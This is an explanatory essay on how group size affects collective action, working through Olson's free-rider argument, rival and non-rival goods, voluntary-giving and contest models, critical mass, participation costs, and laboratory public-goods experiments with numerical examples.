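# Group size and collective action: when small groups cooperate better, when large groups do, and what this implies for AI developers

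## The free-rider problem and the meanings of group size

Collective action is the joint effort of people, firms or states to secure something they all want. The best-known account of how group size affects that effort is by the economist Mancur Olson. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that small groups further their common interests better than large ones. How far that is right depends on what the group wants and on what one means by its size.

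The group wants a collective good, which is a benefit that every member enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. Street lighting is one example, and a tariff is another for the firms in the industry it protects. Olson counts a good as collective if nobody could feasibly withhold it from some members of the group once others have it, so the same good can be collective for one group and not for another. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but not for people who need a ticket to the stands.

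Free riding means enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the temptation to three conditions: what a member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably gives up more by contributing than that contribution brings back to them, and one person's decision has little effect on anyone else's. A member can then reason that the good will be provided anyway if the others contribute, and won't be if they don't, so contributing is a waste either way. If enough members reason like this, the good is never provided, and there is a free-rider problem without any free riders, because there is no good to enjoy. Olson pointed to taxation as a sign of how strong the temptation is. States can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, yet no major modern state has managed to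 support itself through voluntary gifts.

Collective goods can be rival or non-rival. Members divide the benefit of a rival good, so each share shrinks as the group grows. Fish in the open sea are rival, even though nobody can keep other boats away, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest. A non-rival good, such as clean air, benefits every member in full, however many there are.

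### A prisoner's dilemma with five members

In a simple example, five neighbours can each spend 10 on a common project, and every 10 spent gives each of the five a benefit of 4. If all pay, each receives 20 and ends up 10 better off. If one holds back while the other four pay, that neighbour gains 16 and the payers gain 6 each. A neighbour who pays alone loses 6. Whatever the others do, holding back saves 10 and forfeits 4, so a self-interested neighbour holds back. When all five reason this way, nobody pays and each gains nothing, although each would have gained 10 if all had paid.

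Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a choice that is best regardless of what the others choose, but when everybody makes it, everybody is worse off than if nobody had. The outcome in which nobody pays is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only their own. John Nash defined the idea in 1950, and it remains the default prediction for self-interested players. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proved that no adjustment process meeting a short list of basic requirements leads players to such an equilibrium in every game. This hardly matters for the five neighbours, since holding back is each one's best choice at every step.

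A free-rider problem can arise even when holding back is not the best choice in all circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses policing as an example. With no police at all, a resident might well gain from joining a local watch, because one more person in a small band makes a real difference to that resident's own safety. But the same resident has good reason to avoid contributing to a police force that millions already support.

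### Olson's claim and his three kinds of group

Olson claimed that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing the optimal amount of its collective good. He gave three reasons, whose effects add up. First, each member of a larger group receives a smaller fraction of the benefit. Second, any small subset of members also receives a smaller fraction, so a few members are less likely to gain enough to pay for the good themselves. Third, it costs more to find, persuade and organise more people.

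David Hume and Vilfredo Pareto had earlier versions of this idea. Hume wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the plan fails if either backs out, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Pareto, whom *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes at length, wrote about protectionism. He argued that if a measure costs a thousand people one franc each and gives a thousand francs to one person, that person will fight hard for it and the thousand will resist weakly.

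The claim rests on a single member's comparison of cost and benefit. Let C be the cost of providing some of the good, V its value to the whole group, and F the fraction of that value that goes to one member. The member gains from paying the full cost if F × V > C, or equivalently if F > C/V. Olson called a group privileged when at least one member passes this test. Such a group will probably get its good without any organisation. In an intermediate group nobody passes, but the members are few enough to notice whether any one of them contributes. They may or may not get the good, and they will need some coordination first. In a latent group nobody passes, and the members would not notice whether any one of them contributed. Olson expected such a group not to act without selective incentives, meaning rewards that reach only contributors or penalties that reach only non-contributors. Examples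 are an insurance discount for union members and a fine for unpaid tax.

Which kind a group is depends on more than its size. One member with a very large stake can make a fairly big group privileged. For example, the owner of vast estates may lobby for a property-tax cut that also benefits every small homeowner. The large member then bears a disproportionately large share of the cost, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

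If a latent group counts as "large" simply because no member's contribution is noticeable, the claim that large groups fail is true by definition. Olson saw this and restated the claim as an empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want cost more than any one member's share of the benefit. How plausible this is depends heavily on whether the benefit is rival.

### Spending 10 for a rival or a non-rival benefit

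Suppose a group of n members can fund a project for a single payment of 10. If the benefit is rival, the project yields 30 in total, which the members split equally. If the benefit is non-rival, every member gets 4, however many there are. The project is worthwhile for the group if the members' combined benefit exceeds 10, but one member will pay for it alone only if that member's own benefit exceeds 10.

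| Members (n) | Rival: each share | Does one member pay alone? | Group's net gain if someone pays | Non-rival: each benefit | Does one member pay alone? | Group's net gain if someone pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Yes | 20 | 4 | No | −6 |
| 2 | 15 | Yes | 20 | 4 | No | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | Breaks even | 20 | 4 | No | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | No | 20 | 4 | No | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | No | 20 | 4 | No | 30 |
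| 100 | 0.30 | No | 20 | 4 | No | 390 |

The rival project is always worth 20 to the group. Either member of a pair would pay for it, getting 15 back for 10, but nobody in a group of four or more would. Growth alone removes the incentive, as Olson claimed. His own example is an industry whose firms all want a higher price. Leaving production costs aside, a firm gains from holding back its output only if its share of the market is at least as large as the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales that the industry loses when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is a quarter, a firm with a quarter of the market will hold back, but no firm will in an industry of a thousand equal firms.

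The non-rival project is different. One person should not buy it, and neither should a pair, because their combined benefit of 8 is less than the cost of 10. A group of three or more should buy it, but no member will pay for it alone at any group size. Adding members does not weaken anyone's incentive, since each person always gains 4 from a project that costs 10, but it does increase the group's loss from failing to act.

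If the non-rival benefit rises from 4 to 12, any member would gain from paying the full cost of 10 alone, whether the group has two members or two million. Olson conceded this case in a footnote but dismissed it as empirically trivial. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, think that non-rival goods, whose cost does not rise with the number who share them, are not trivial. Lobbying for a tax loophole, for example, may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. By contrast, a university department buying shared computer terminals needs ten times as many for ten times the staff. They argue that Olson's logic holds for goods like the terminals, but that few collective goods are of this kind. When nobody pays for a non-rival good, they blame its high cost rather than the number who share it. The same explanation applies when each member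 would gain 4 from a good that costs 10.

Larger groups can also have an advantage when their members differ in interest and resources. Oliver and Marwell imagined university computer centres deciding whether to pay for a link to BITNET, an early academic network, when one user in a hundred has both the interest and the funds to cover the whole fee. A centre with at least one such user is what Olson called a "privileged" group. The chance that a centre with n users is privileged is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for 10 users, 63 percent for 100, and near certainty for 1,000.

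### What a large group does worse at

The claim that large groups do worse can mean that each member gives less, that the group provides less in total, or that the group provides a smaller share of the best possible amount. The best amount is the point past which further spending would cost more than the benefit it brought to all the members combined.

These measures can change differently as a group grows. Oliver and Marwell observe that after a power cut, a smaller proportion of households may call the electricity company when the affected area is large, even though more calls come in altogether. The share of the best amount can also fall while the total stays the same. Suppose the first unit of a good costs 10 and brings 12 to every member, and a second unit also costs 10 but brings each member only 4 more. Some member will buy the first unit, unless they all keep waiting for each other,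 which Olson thought unlikely to last. Nobody will buy the second, because the buyer would spend 10 to gain 4. With one or two members, one unit is the best amount, since a second would bring the group at most 8. With three members, a second unit would bring 12, so the best amount is two units, but the group still buys only one. Between one member and three, average spending falls from 10 to 3.33, total spending stays at 10, and the group goes from having all of the best amount to having half of it.

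Olson made two of these claims in a single sentence: a larger group falls further short of the best amount of a collective good, and it is less likely to get even a minimal amount. *Free Riding and Collective Action* separates a weaker hypothesis, that groups supply too little of a collective good, from a stronger one, that they sometimes supply none, and links the stronger to Olson. The weaker hypothesis is much safer. Esteban and Ray report general agreement that members give less as their group grows, but smaller individual efforts can still add up to a larger total, and the total is what counts in a contest between lobbies.

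### Who benefits, who must act and who must agree

"Group size" can mean the number who benefit, the number who must act to produce the good, or the number who must agree before anyone acts. These numbers usually differ, but in Hume's example all three are two, because both neighbours benefit, both dig, and both must agree.

In the earlier example, spending 10 brings 4 to every member. Three members who split the bill pay 3.33 each and come out ahead, whether the group has ten members or ten thousand, though each would gain more if someone else paid their share. With the rival benefit of 30, the members who split the bill come out ahead only if they make up more than a third of the group, which means at least 4 out of ten or 34 out of a hundred.

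The number of people who must act can even fall as the number who benefit rises. In another of Oliver and Marwell's examples, computer users pool money for a $125 program and are willing to give $5 on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people. If willingness varies and a few users are unusually generous, the biggest givers can cover the cost with 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. Oliver and Marwell call these people the critical mass. They have to find one another first, but that may be easier than it sounds, because rich people tend to know other rich people and activists go to the same events.

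Some of the evidence looks different once the meanings of group size are separated. Olson cited research by John James, who found that subgroups that took action in a large bank averaged 6.5 members, against 14 for those that did not, and that US Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4. These are counts of the people who must agree and act. A Senate subcommittee works on laws for the whole country, so its size is not evidence that a large public gets worse laws than a small one. Oliver and Marwell cite studies of the 1960s which found that riots were more likely where the Black population was larger, and that the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of campus demonstrations. These studies counted the people from whom some minimum number of activists could come.

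How many members must agree also depends on the good. Firms that restrict output to keep up a price usually need every firm in the industry to take part, because a single outsider can expand and take the whole gain. Each firm can therefore demand a larger share by threatening to stay out. Firms lobbying for a tariff don't need everyone to join, because a firm that pays nothing still gets the tariff but takes little or nothing from the others. The lobby therefore welcomes any firm willing to join. Olson called the price-fixers an exclusive group and the lobbyists an inclusive one.

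Group size affects collective action in several ways, and not all in the same direction. A larger group leaves each member a smaller share of the benefit if the benefit is rival. The effect of size also depends on the aggregation rule, which determines whether the group's result is the sum of individual efforts, the best single effort or the weakest one. Adding members makes both an outstanding effort and a feeble one more likely. When the same members deal with each other repeatedly, size affects whether the threat of retaliation can keep them contributing. Bargaining tends to get harder as more people have to consent. Monitoring whether members do what they agreed to do can also get harder when nobody sees everybody. *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'* (Taylor, 1987) points out that punishing those who break their word is itself a collective good, which each member would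 rather leave someone else to provide.

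## Voluntary giving: why each member gives less and when the total rises

In the examples so far, a member either paid a fixed sum or paid nothing. Members of many groups can choose how much to give, and can give less when others give more. In economists' standard model of that choice, a larger group raises more money than a smaller one but falls further short of what would be best for its members.

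### How much each member gives

Suppose each of n members has an income w and divides it between private spending, x, and a gift to a non-rival good. The gifts add up to G. A member's satisfaction is x¹⁻ᵃ × Gᵃ, where a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the member cares about the good. Each member treats the others' gifts as fixed when choosing their own.

A member keeps giving until one more unit of private spending would be worth exactly as much to them as one more unit of the collective good. With this formula, that happens when x = G(1 − a)/a. Private spending and gifts together use up the group's whole income, so nx + G = nw. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the total in equilibrium:

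G = naw / (n(1 − a) + a)

This is too little, because a unit of the good benefits all n members but the person paying for it counts only their own benefit. If members counted everybody's benefit, each would give the fraction a of their income and the total would be naw, the best amount. The group therefore reaches 1/(n(1 − a) + a) of that amount, a fraction that shrinks as n grows.

With an income of 100 each, and members who care equally about the two kinds of spending (a = 1/2), the results are:

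| Members (n) | Each gives | Group's total | Best total | Total as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 67% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 500 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.0 | 5,000 | 2% |

*Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (Chamberlin, 1974) attributes to Olson the conclusions that larger groups fall further short of the best amount and that they provide less in absolute terms. In this example, the first conclusion holds but the second doesn't, because the newcomers' gifts more than make up for the drop in each member's gift. However many people join, though, the total never reaches 100, which is twice what one person would have provided alone.

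A member of the group of ten is also better off than someone on their own. The satisfaction formula gives a lone person a score of 50, a member of a pair 66.7 and a member of a group of ten 90.9. But if all ten had given half their income, each would have scored 158. Members of a large group can thus be better off than members of smaller groups and still fall further short of the score they could have reached.

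### Why members cut back by less than others give

The total rises because each member cuts back by less than the others give. In the example, a member's best gift is 50 minus half of whatever the others give. A person alone gives 50. A newcomer then gives 25, the first member cuts back to 37.5, and the adjustments continue until both give 33.3. The first member gives 16.7 less than before, but the newcomer adds 33.3, so the total rises from 50 to about 67.

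Members cut back by only half because other people's gifts give them part of the good for free, which makes them better off. They use some of that gain to have more of the good and some to have more of everything else. Economists call this an income effect. Chamberlin calls a collective good "normal" if members respond to one more unit from others by cutting their own gifts by less than a unit, "inferior" if they cut them by a unit or more, and "superior" if they give more. Chamberlin set superior goods aside as implausible because a group that wanted one might put all its resources into it.

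Olson's argument leaves out income effects, apart from a footnote. Without them, each unit that others give reduces a member's own giving by one unit, and the total stays the same at every group size. This describes some groups reasonably well. A firm lobbying for a tariff will spend until one more dollar of lobbying raises its own profit by only a dollar. If the tariff is worth the same to each firm however many there are, total lobbying stops at the same level in an industry of three firms as in one of thirty. So even on Olson's assumption, adding members doesn't by itself reduce the supply of a non-rival good.

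For the benefit to fall, the good has to be at least partly rival, which Chamberlin calls a congestion effect. Chamberlin finds that supply rises with group size for inclusive goods, which newcomers can enjoy without reducing anyone else's benefit, and falls for exclusive ones, where newcomers take from the rest. To add congestion to the example, let each member's benefit be G/nᵇ instead of G, where b is 0 for a non-rival good and 1 for one that the members divide completely. With this particular satisfaction formula, congestion doesn't change what anyone gives. If b is 1, each member of a pair receives 33.3, and each member of a group of ten only 9.1. If b is just 0.1, the benefit rises from 50 for one person to about 72 for nine, then falls, returning to 50 at a thousand members and continuing to fall as the group grows. So a good that seems almost perfectly non-rival in a small group may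 be noticeably congested in a very large one.

The model also holds wages and prices fixed as the group grows. That is reasonable for a residents' association but less so for a whole economy, where more people also means more workers and buyers. *Revisiting the 'group-size paradox'* (Sanyal, 2025) compares two models that let wages and prices change. In the earlier one, by Parimal Bag and Debasis Mondal, firms with some market power sell many varieties of a private good. The total given to the collective good rises with group size if the private and collective goods are complements, meaning that people want less of one when the other becomes more expensive. If they are substitutes, so that people switch from one to the other, the total rises and then falls. Sanyal's model has a single private good and a competitive industry. In that model, the effect is unclear for complements, while for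 substitutes the total rises, provided that firms' demand for labour hardly responds to the wage. When the group is a country, assumptions about markets can therefore determine the direction of the effect.

### Rich members, poor members and who still gives

When incomes differ, the model produces a severe form of what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A member gives until x = G(1 − a)/a. This condition doesn't depend on the member's income, so everyone who gives ends up with the same private spending. If two members have incomes of 120 and 80, and a is still one half, the richer gives 53.3, four times the poorer's 13.3. Each has 66.7 left, so the richer member ends up no better off.

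The total is 66.7, the same as when both had 100. Moving income from one donor to another does not change the total as long as both keep giving. With incomes of 150 and 50, the poorer member gives nothing and the richer gives 75, so greater inequality now increases the total. Olson expected unequal groups to do better for a similar reason. In Olson's simplest case, the member with the most to gain pays for everything. Olson concedes in the footnote on income effects that this is too extreme, because a member who has paid a lot starts to value the remaining money more.

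All of these results assume that the members choose simultaneously. If the member with 120 can instead commit to a gift first, knowing that the other will respond, its best commitment is only 20. The poorer member then gives 30, more than the richer one, and the total drops from 66.7 to 50. A large member that can credibly announce that it will do little may therefore exploit smaller members more than they exploit it. Simultaneous choice seems to describe many small donors better than it describes a few powerful members who watch each other's announcements.

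*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that when incomes are unequal, the fraction of members who give falls toward zero as the group grows. A member gives only if their income exceeds the amount that donors keep for private spending. A larger group gives more in total, which raises that cut-off, and the less wealthy donors stop giving one after another.

Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 200. In a group of 100, the 13 richest members give a total of 174. A group of 10,000 has 140 donors and a group of a million has about 1,400, so the number of donors rises with group size while their share of the group falls from 13 percent to 0.14 percent. The group of a million raises just under 200 in total, though the best amount would be 50 million.

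Real charities don't match the model's predictions, and Andreoni concluded that the model was wrong. People who care only about the result should stop giving when strangers supply it, so donors must have other motives. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, Andreoni (1990) proposed that they also give to feel a "warm glow" or to avoid guilt and social pressure, and other people's gifts can't satisfy those motives.

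Even a small warm glow considerably changes the effect of group size. Suppose members again have equal incomes of 100, but put a weight of 0.5 on private spending, 0.4 on the group's total and 0.1 on the size of their own gift. A person alone still gives 50. In a group of ten each gives 21.9, and in a very large group gifts level off at 16.7 instead of falling toward zero. A thousand members raise about 16,700, where a thousand without the warm glow would raise less than 100. Each member still gives less than the best amount, which is 50, but the group always raises at least a third of the best total, however large it becomes. Olson's claim that larger groups fall ever further short therefore depends on people caring only about results. Laboratory experiments can test that assumption more directly than records of charity can.

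People in large groups can also keep giving when they want to make up for harm they do themselves. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen, 2007) models people who buy environmental offsets, such as payments to cancel their own carbon emissions. In the model, the average donation doesn't fall to zero as the population grows, because more people means more damage to offset as well as more donors. A member therefore can't assume that others have already dealt with the problem.

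### What a critical mass needs

In the giving model, a group can buy any amount of the good, a little at a time. Many goods, such as a bridge or a new law, are all-or-nothing, and Oliver and Marwell's case for large groups concerns goods of this kind. Whether large groups do better depends on both how fast the cost rises with the number who share the good and how much the members differ. If the cost hardly rises, almost any variety among the members favours large groups. If it rises steeply, large groups do as well as small ones only when their members are very unequal.

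Suppose one person in 100 would pay 100 for a good alone, one in 10,000 would pay 1,000, and one in a million would pay 10,000. As in the BITNET example, a group of 100 that needs a good costing 100 then has a 63 percent chance of including someone who will buy it. If the group grows to 10,000 and the cost stays at 100, the group is practically certain to include a buyer. If the cost rises tenfold, to 1,000, the chance is still 63 percent. If the cost rises in proportion to the members, to 10,000, the chance falls to 1 percent, and Olson is right. But if one person in 10,000, rather than one in a million, would pay 10,000, the chance would be 63 percent even with a proportional cost.

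A very large group gains little from its size unless its exceptional members are far more willing to give than the average member. In Oliver and Marwell's example of the $125 computer program, a few very generous users let a group of 10,000 manage with less than half as many buyers as a group of 100. When willingness followed a symmetrical, bell-shaped spread around the same average, the number of buyers fell only from 20 to 16.

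A critical mass can also bring in people who would do nothing alone. Organisers can pay for a mass mailing that makes it easy to send a small donation, or plan a march that others only have to turn up to. The larger the population that shares the interest, the more this investment can yield. A large group might need only 5 percent of its resources for a good that would take everything a small group has. Oliver and Marwell also think the wealthy succeed politically because their money lets them act together, not because they are few.

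Oliver and Marwell complain in their 2001 retrospective, *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, that other scholars often misread this argument to mean that a few committed people will always set off a larger movement. A few people can do this when the first contributions achieve little and later ones achieve more, because the early contributors get the group past the unrewarding stage and make it worthwhile for others to join. When the first contributions achieve the most, the critical mass provides the good and everyone else can free ride. In Oliver and Marwell's simulations, differences in how much members care generally improved the group's results, but differences in resources helped only sometimes, and extreme differences could do harm.

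Their argument depends on members who differ and can find each other. Without those conditions, the effect of size can reverse, even for a good whose cost is fixed. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) studied groups of identical members who each decide whether to pay the same non-refundable cost. The group gets the good only if enough members pay, and at least two must. Because nothing distinguishes the members, in all but the smallest groups each one in effect decides partly at random whether to pay. Nöldeke and Peña proved that the probability of getting the good falls as the group grows, even in the best of the equilibria in which all members behave alike.

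If two payers are enough and paying costs a fifth of what the good is worth to each member, a group of two will succeed for certain, because each knows that both must pay. Groups of three succeed 96 percent of the time, groups of five 87 percent and groups of ten 79 percent, and the success rate approaches 72 percent for very large groups. As the group grows, each member is less sure that their own payment is needed. The decline is limited, and two members could prevent it by agreeing with each other to pay. But it means that Oliver and Marwell's larger pool of potential contributors is an advantage only if something singles out who will contribute.

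### Groups that compete for a prize

Groups often want something that another group is trying to stop them from getting. Esteban and Ray modelled this kind of contest and found that a large group can beat a small one even when the winners have to divide the prize. Economists had generally accepted Olson's claim for divided prizes and disputed it only for non-rival ones.

In the model, each member of each group chooses how much effort to contribute. A group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so a group that supplies 60 percent of the effort wins 60 percent of the time. The prize can be non-rival within the winning group, like a change in abortion law, or a sum to divide, like a fixed budget for health care, or a mixture. The losing groups get nothing. Members add effort until the burden of one more unit equals what that unit adds to their own expected benefit.

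The result depends on how steeply that cost rises. Esteban and Ray measure this by the elasticity of marginal cost, the percentage by which the cost of the next unit of effort rises when a member's effort rises by 1 percent. If every unit costs the same, the elasticity is 0. If the total cost rises with the square of effort, so that twice the effort costs four times as much, it is 1. Above 1, a larger group always has the better chance of winning, even if its members divide the whole prize. At exactly 1, group size does not affect the chance of winning a fully divided prize, but the larger group has the better chance if any part of the prize is non-rival.

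In a contest between a group of 80 and a group of 10, the ratio of the larger group's chance of winning to the smaller group's is a power of 8. The exponent is (e − 1)/(e + 1) for a divided prize and e/(e + 1) for a non-rival prize, where e is the elasticity.

| Total cost of effort rises with | Elasticity (e) | Larger group's chance, divided prize | Larger group's chance, non-rival prize |
|---|---|---|---|
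| Effort itself | 0 | 11% | 50% |
| Effort to the power 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| The square of effort | 1 | 50% | 74% |
| The cube of effort | 2 | 67% | 80% |

A larger group can spread the work more thinly. If a campaign needs 800 hours of volunteering, ten people would have to give 80 hours each, and the last of those hours would cut into their sleep or paid work. Eighty people would need to give only ten hours each, which they would hardly miss. But if the prize is divided among the members, each of the 80 has only an eighth as much to gain as each of the ten, so each will do less. If the burden on a member rises with the square of their effort, each does exactly an eighth as much and the two groups give the same total. If the burden rises faster than that, the larger group gives more in total. Each member's effort then falls by less than their stake does, because cutting back soon brings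 them to hours that are very little burden.

When the elasticity lies between 0 and 1 and the prize is mixed, growth helps a group if the non-rival part makes up a large enough share of what each member stands to receive. The minimum share is half if the elasticity is 0.5 and a fifth if it is 0.8. The non-rival share rises as the group grows. Suppose a victory is worth 1 to every member and also brings in 100 for them to divide. The non-rival part is an eleventh of each member's benefit in a group of ten and half in a group of a hundred. Beyond some size, further growth therefore raises the chance of winning, unless the prize is entirely divided or every unit of effort is equally burdensome.

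Time probably fits the condition better than money does. A day has only 24 hours, so each hour given up makes the rest more valuable, whereas a rich lobby that can borrow freely pays about the same for its millionth dollar as for its first. Esteban and Ray therefore expect campaigns over welfare or job training, where people mostly give time, to involve large groups, and campaigns for tariffs and tax cuts to come from narrow ones. They also point to the old advice to divide and conquer, which would be bad advice if splitting up opponents made them more effective. This is suggestive, but a ruler may also divide opponents so that they will fight each other. Esteban and Ray also do not measure how steeply the cost of lobbying rises in practice.

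Members of a large group can be worse off than members of a small one even though their group wins more often. Suppose the prize in the contest above is 2,400 and cost rises with the cube of effort. The larger group wins two times out of three, but its members would get only 30 each, so each can expect 20. The smaller group wins one time out of three, but its members would get 240 each, so each can expect 80. Esteban and Ray proved that members of larger groups generally do worse when the prize is divided, even after subtracting the cost of effort. When the prize is non-rival, larger groups win more often and their members are also better off.

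### When taking part has a cost of its own

Esteban and Ray assume that a very small contribution is almost no burden to the member who makes it, so a huge group can win by collecting a tiny amount from everyone. In reality, a member may have to read about the issue, travel to a meeting or fill in a form before contributing anything. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, first applied the model to an ordinary collective good instead of a contest and found that Esteban and Ray's results still held. When they then added a small fixed cost of taking part to account for such steps, they recovered one of Olson's central claims, that large groups fail to provide a good if it is rival enough.

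The contest between the groups of 80 and 10 shows why. With the prize of 2,400, a member of the smaller group gains about 3.7 by contributing if the others keep contributing, while a member of the larger group gains less than 0.06. If contributing cost 0.10, each of the 80 would therefore do better not to contribute. Some might still do so, because one person's effort makes more difference when fewer others contribute. But each member's share of the prize shrinks as the group grows. In a group of more than 24,000, that share is worth less than the 0.10 cost, so nobody would contribute even if doing so guaranteed victory.

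*Public good provision with participation costs* (Conlon and Pecorino, 2022) shows that, when taking part has a cost, whether large groups keep providing a good depends only on whether the benefit each person gets from a fixed total eventually shrinks to nothing as the group grows. If it does, a member's gain from contributing also shrinks to nothing, and at some size it no longer covers the cost of taking part. This holds even where, without that cost, members would have become better and better off as the group grew, and also where the group raises its money through a lottery with a prize for one contributor. Pecorino and Temimi had mistakenly thought that large groups would keep providing a good that was only slightly rival.

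This is a strong theoretical result, but it doesn't establish the group size at which contributions stop. If a benefit shrinks with the tenth root of the number of members, the group has to grow about a thousandfold before the benefit from a fixed total falls by half. For such a good, contributions might stop only at a size that could easily exceed the population of any country. The result matters more for goods that members clearly divide, such as a budget or a quota.

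With a fully non-rival good, a cost of taking part reduces the number of donors but doesn't stop the supply. In the giving model at the start of this section, where each member has an income of 100, suppose anyone who gives must first spend 1 on arrangements. Between five and ten members will then give, whether the group has ten members or ten million, and the total will be between 82.5 and 90. Nobody else gives, because the little they would add isn't worth spending 1 on arrangements. The donors won't all stop, because each would start giving again if the others stopped.

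### How much of Olson's claim survives

The claim that larger groups fall further short of the best amount has held up best. It follows from the giving model for both rival and non-rival goods, provided that members choose independently, care only about the result, and contribute to a common total. The claim that larger groups provide less in absolute terms also requires that the good be rival and, if the burden of effort rises steeply, that taking part carry a burden of its own. Both conditions are common enough to keep Olson's argument useful, especially for large numbers of people with small stakes in a fixed sum of money. They are much less plausible for a law or a discovery that benefits everyone in full.

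Oliver and Marwell went further in their retrospective and wrote that "there are no general principles of collective action." In their view, the effect of numbers depends on how contributions turn into results. Liu and Sandler (2024) examined a wide range of aggregation rules in *Public goods, group size, and provision aggregation* and similarly found that the effect of group size on supply depends on the rule. The giving model above adds up members' gifts, so one member's gift can replace another's. Members have quite different reasons to hold back when a good depends on its weakest or its best contributor.

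## Experiments on giving in groups of two to a thousand

Olson's argument assumes that people care only about results. Economists have tested this by giving people money and letting them choose how much to put into a common account. Participants give more than self-interest predicts in groups of every size, and whether larger groups give less depends mainly on how each member's return changes as the group grows. In nearly all of these experiments, everyone's result depends on the total contributed, unlike in weakest-effort games, where it depends on the lowest contribution.

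### The public-goods game

In the standard experiment, called the public-goods game, each of n participants receives w tokens and decides how many to give to the common account. Every participant then earns the same return from the account, whoever gave to it. Someone who gives g tokens earns

w − g + m × G

where G is the total that all members give, including g, and m is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), which is what each member gets back when one member contributes one token. The experimenter sets m below 1, so that each token given leaves the giver 1 − m worse off, and above 1/n, so that the token brings the group more than it costs. A self-interested participant therefore gives nothing, however large the group is. Participants usually play ten rounds with the same anonymous partners and learn after each round how much the group gave.

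An experimenter who adds members has to decide what happens to the MPCR. Suppose each participant has 20 tokens and a group of 4 with an MPCR of 0.4 grows to 40:

| | 4 members, MPCR 0.4 | 40 members, MPCR 0.4 | 40 members, MPCR 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver's loss per token given | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Gain to all the others per token given | 1.20 | 15.60 | 1.56 |
| Givers needed for each to come out ahead | 3 | 3 | 26 |
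| Each member's gain if all give everything | 12 | 300 | 12 |

When a group grows from 4 to 40 members, the good is non-rival if the marginal per capita return (MPCR) stays at 0.4. If the MPCR falls to 0.04, the good is in effect rival, because 40 people divide the 1.6 per token that 4 people divided before. If people then gave less, the reason could be the larger group or the smaller return. Experimenters who want to isolate the effect of group size therefore hold the MPCR fixed. But each token then does the other members 13 times as much good in total, so a participant who cares about them has more reason to give.

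### More members at the same MPCR

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 at MPCRs of 0.30 and 0.75. Critics objected that ten people are not a large group. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, therefore ran 87 more experiments with 1,908 participants, in groups of up to 100. Their laboratories could not seat so many, so in most of the experiments students logged on once every few days and earned extra course credit instead of cash. The table shows the average percentage of tokens given, as calculated by Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015) in *Cooperation in small groups*:

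| Experiment | MPCR | 4 members | 10 members | 40 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 0.30 | 13% | 29% | – | – |
| 1988 | 0.75 | 50% | 46% | – | – |
| 1994 | 0.30 | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| 1994 | 0.75 | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

Larger groups gave more at the low MPCR, but size made no clear difference at the high MPCR. The software in the 1994 experiments recorded absent students as giving nothing. In groups of 4 with the low MPCR, up to 60 percent of students missed the later rounds, compared with 35 to 45 percent in groups of 100, so absence may explain some of the gap between small and large groups. It can't explain the whole gap, because Isaac and colleagues also ran three experiments in which 40 people played for cash in a single session, and these groups gave more than those playing for course credit.

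An MPCR of 0.30 is very high for a group of 100, since every token given creates 30. Olson was thinking of contributions too small for anyone to notice. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, first circulated as a working paper in 2018, came closer to that case by linking laboratories at four German universities, so that up to 100 students could play at once for cash. They ran eight groups for each combination of size and MPCR. Over ten rounds, the larger groups gave these percentages of their money:

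| MPCR | 20 members | 30 members | 40 members | 60 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | – | – | – | 11% | 13% |
| 0.04 | – | 10% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.06 | 12% | 20% | 19% | 26% | – |
| 0.12 | – | 26% | 31% | – | – |

At a given MPCR, larger groups nearly always gave more. Small changes in the MPCR mattered at least as much. In groups of 60, raising it from 0.02 to 0.04 almost doubled giving. Groups of 8 with an MPCR of 0.25 gave 27 percent, not significantly more than the 23 percent that groups of 100 gave with an MPCR of 0.04.

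Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong to expect large groups with tiny individual returns to provide almost nothing, but the early rounds support this better than the later ones. In groups of 100 where a euro given returned two cents to the giver, participants gave 32 percent in the first round. By the tenth round they gave less than 4 percent, close to what Olson predicted, while the groups of 8 still gave 13 percent.

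Group size has a similar effect outside universities. In *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) recruited 1,110 people from the general population and put them in groups of 10, 40 or 100. A tenfold increase in group size raised efficiency by 10 percent. Giving started at about the same level in groups of all sizes but declined more slowly in the larger ones. The proportion of people who gave nothing did not change with group size, although participants kept expecting more free riders in larger groups.

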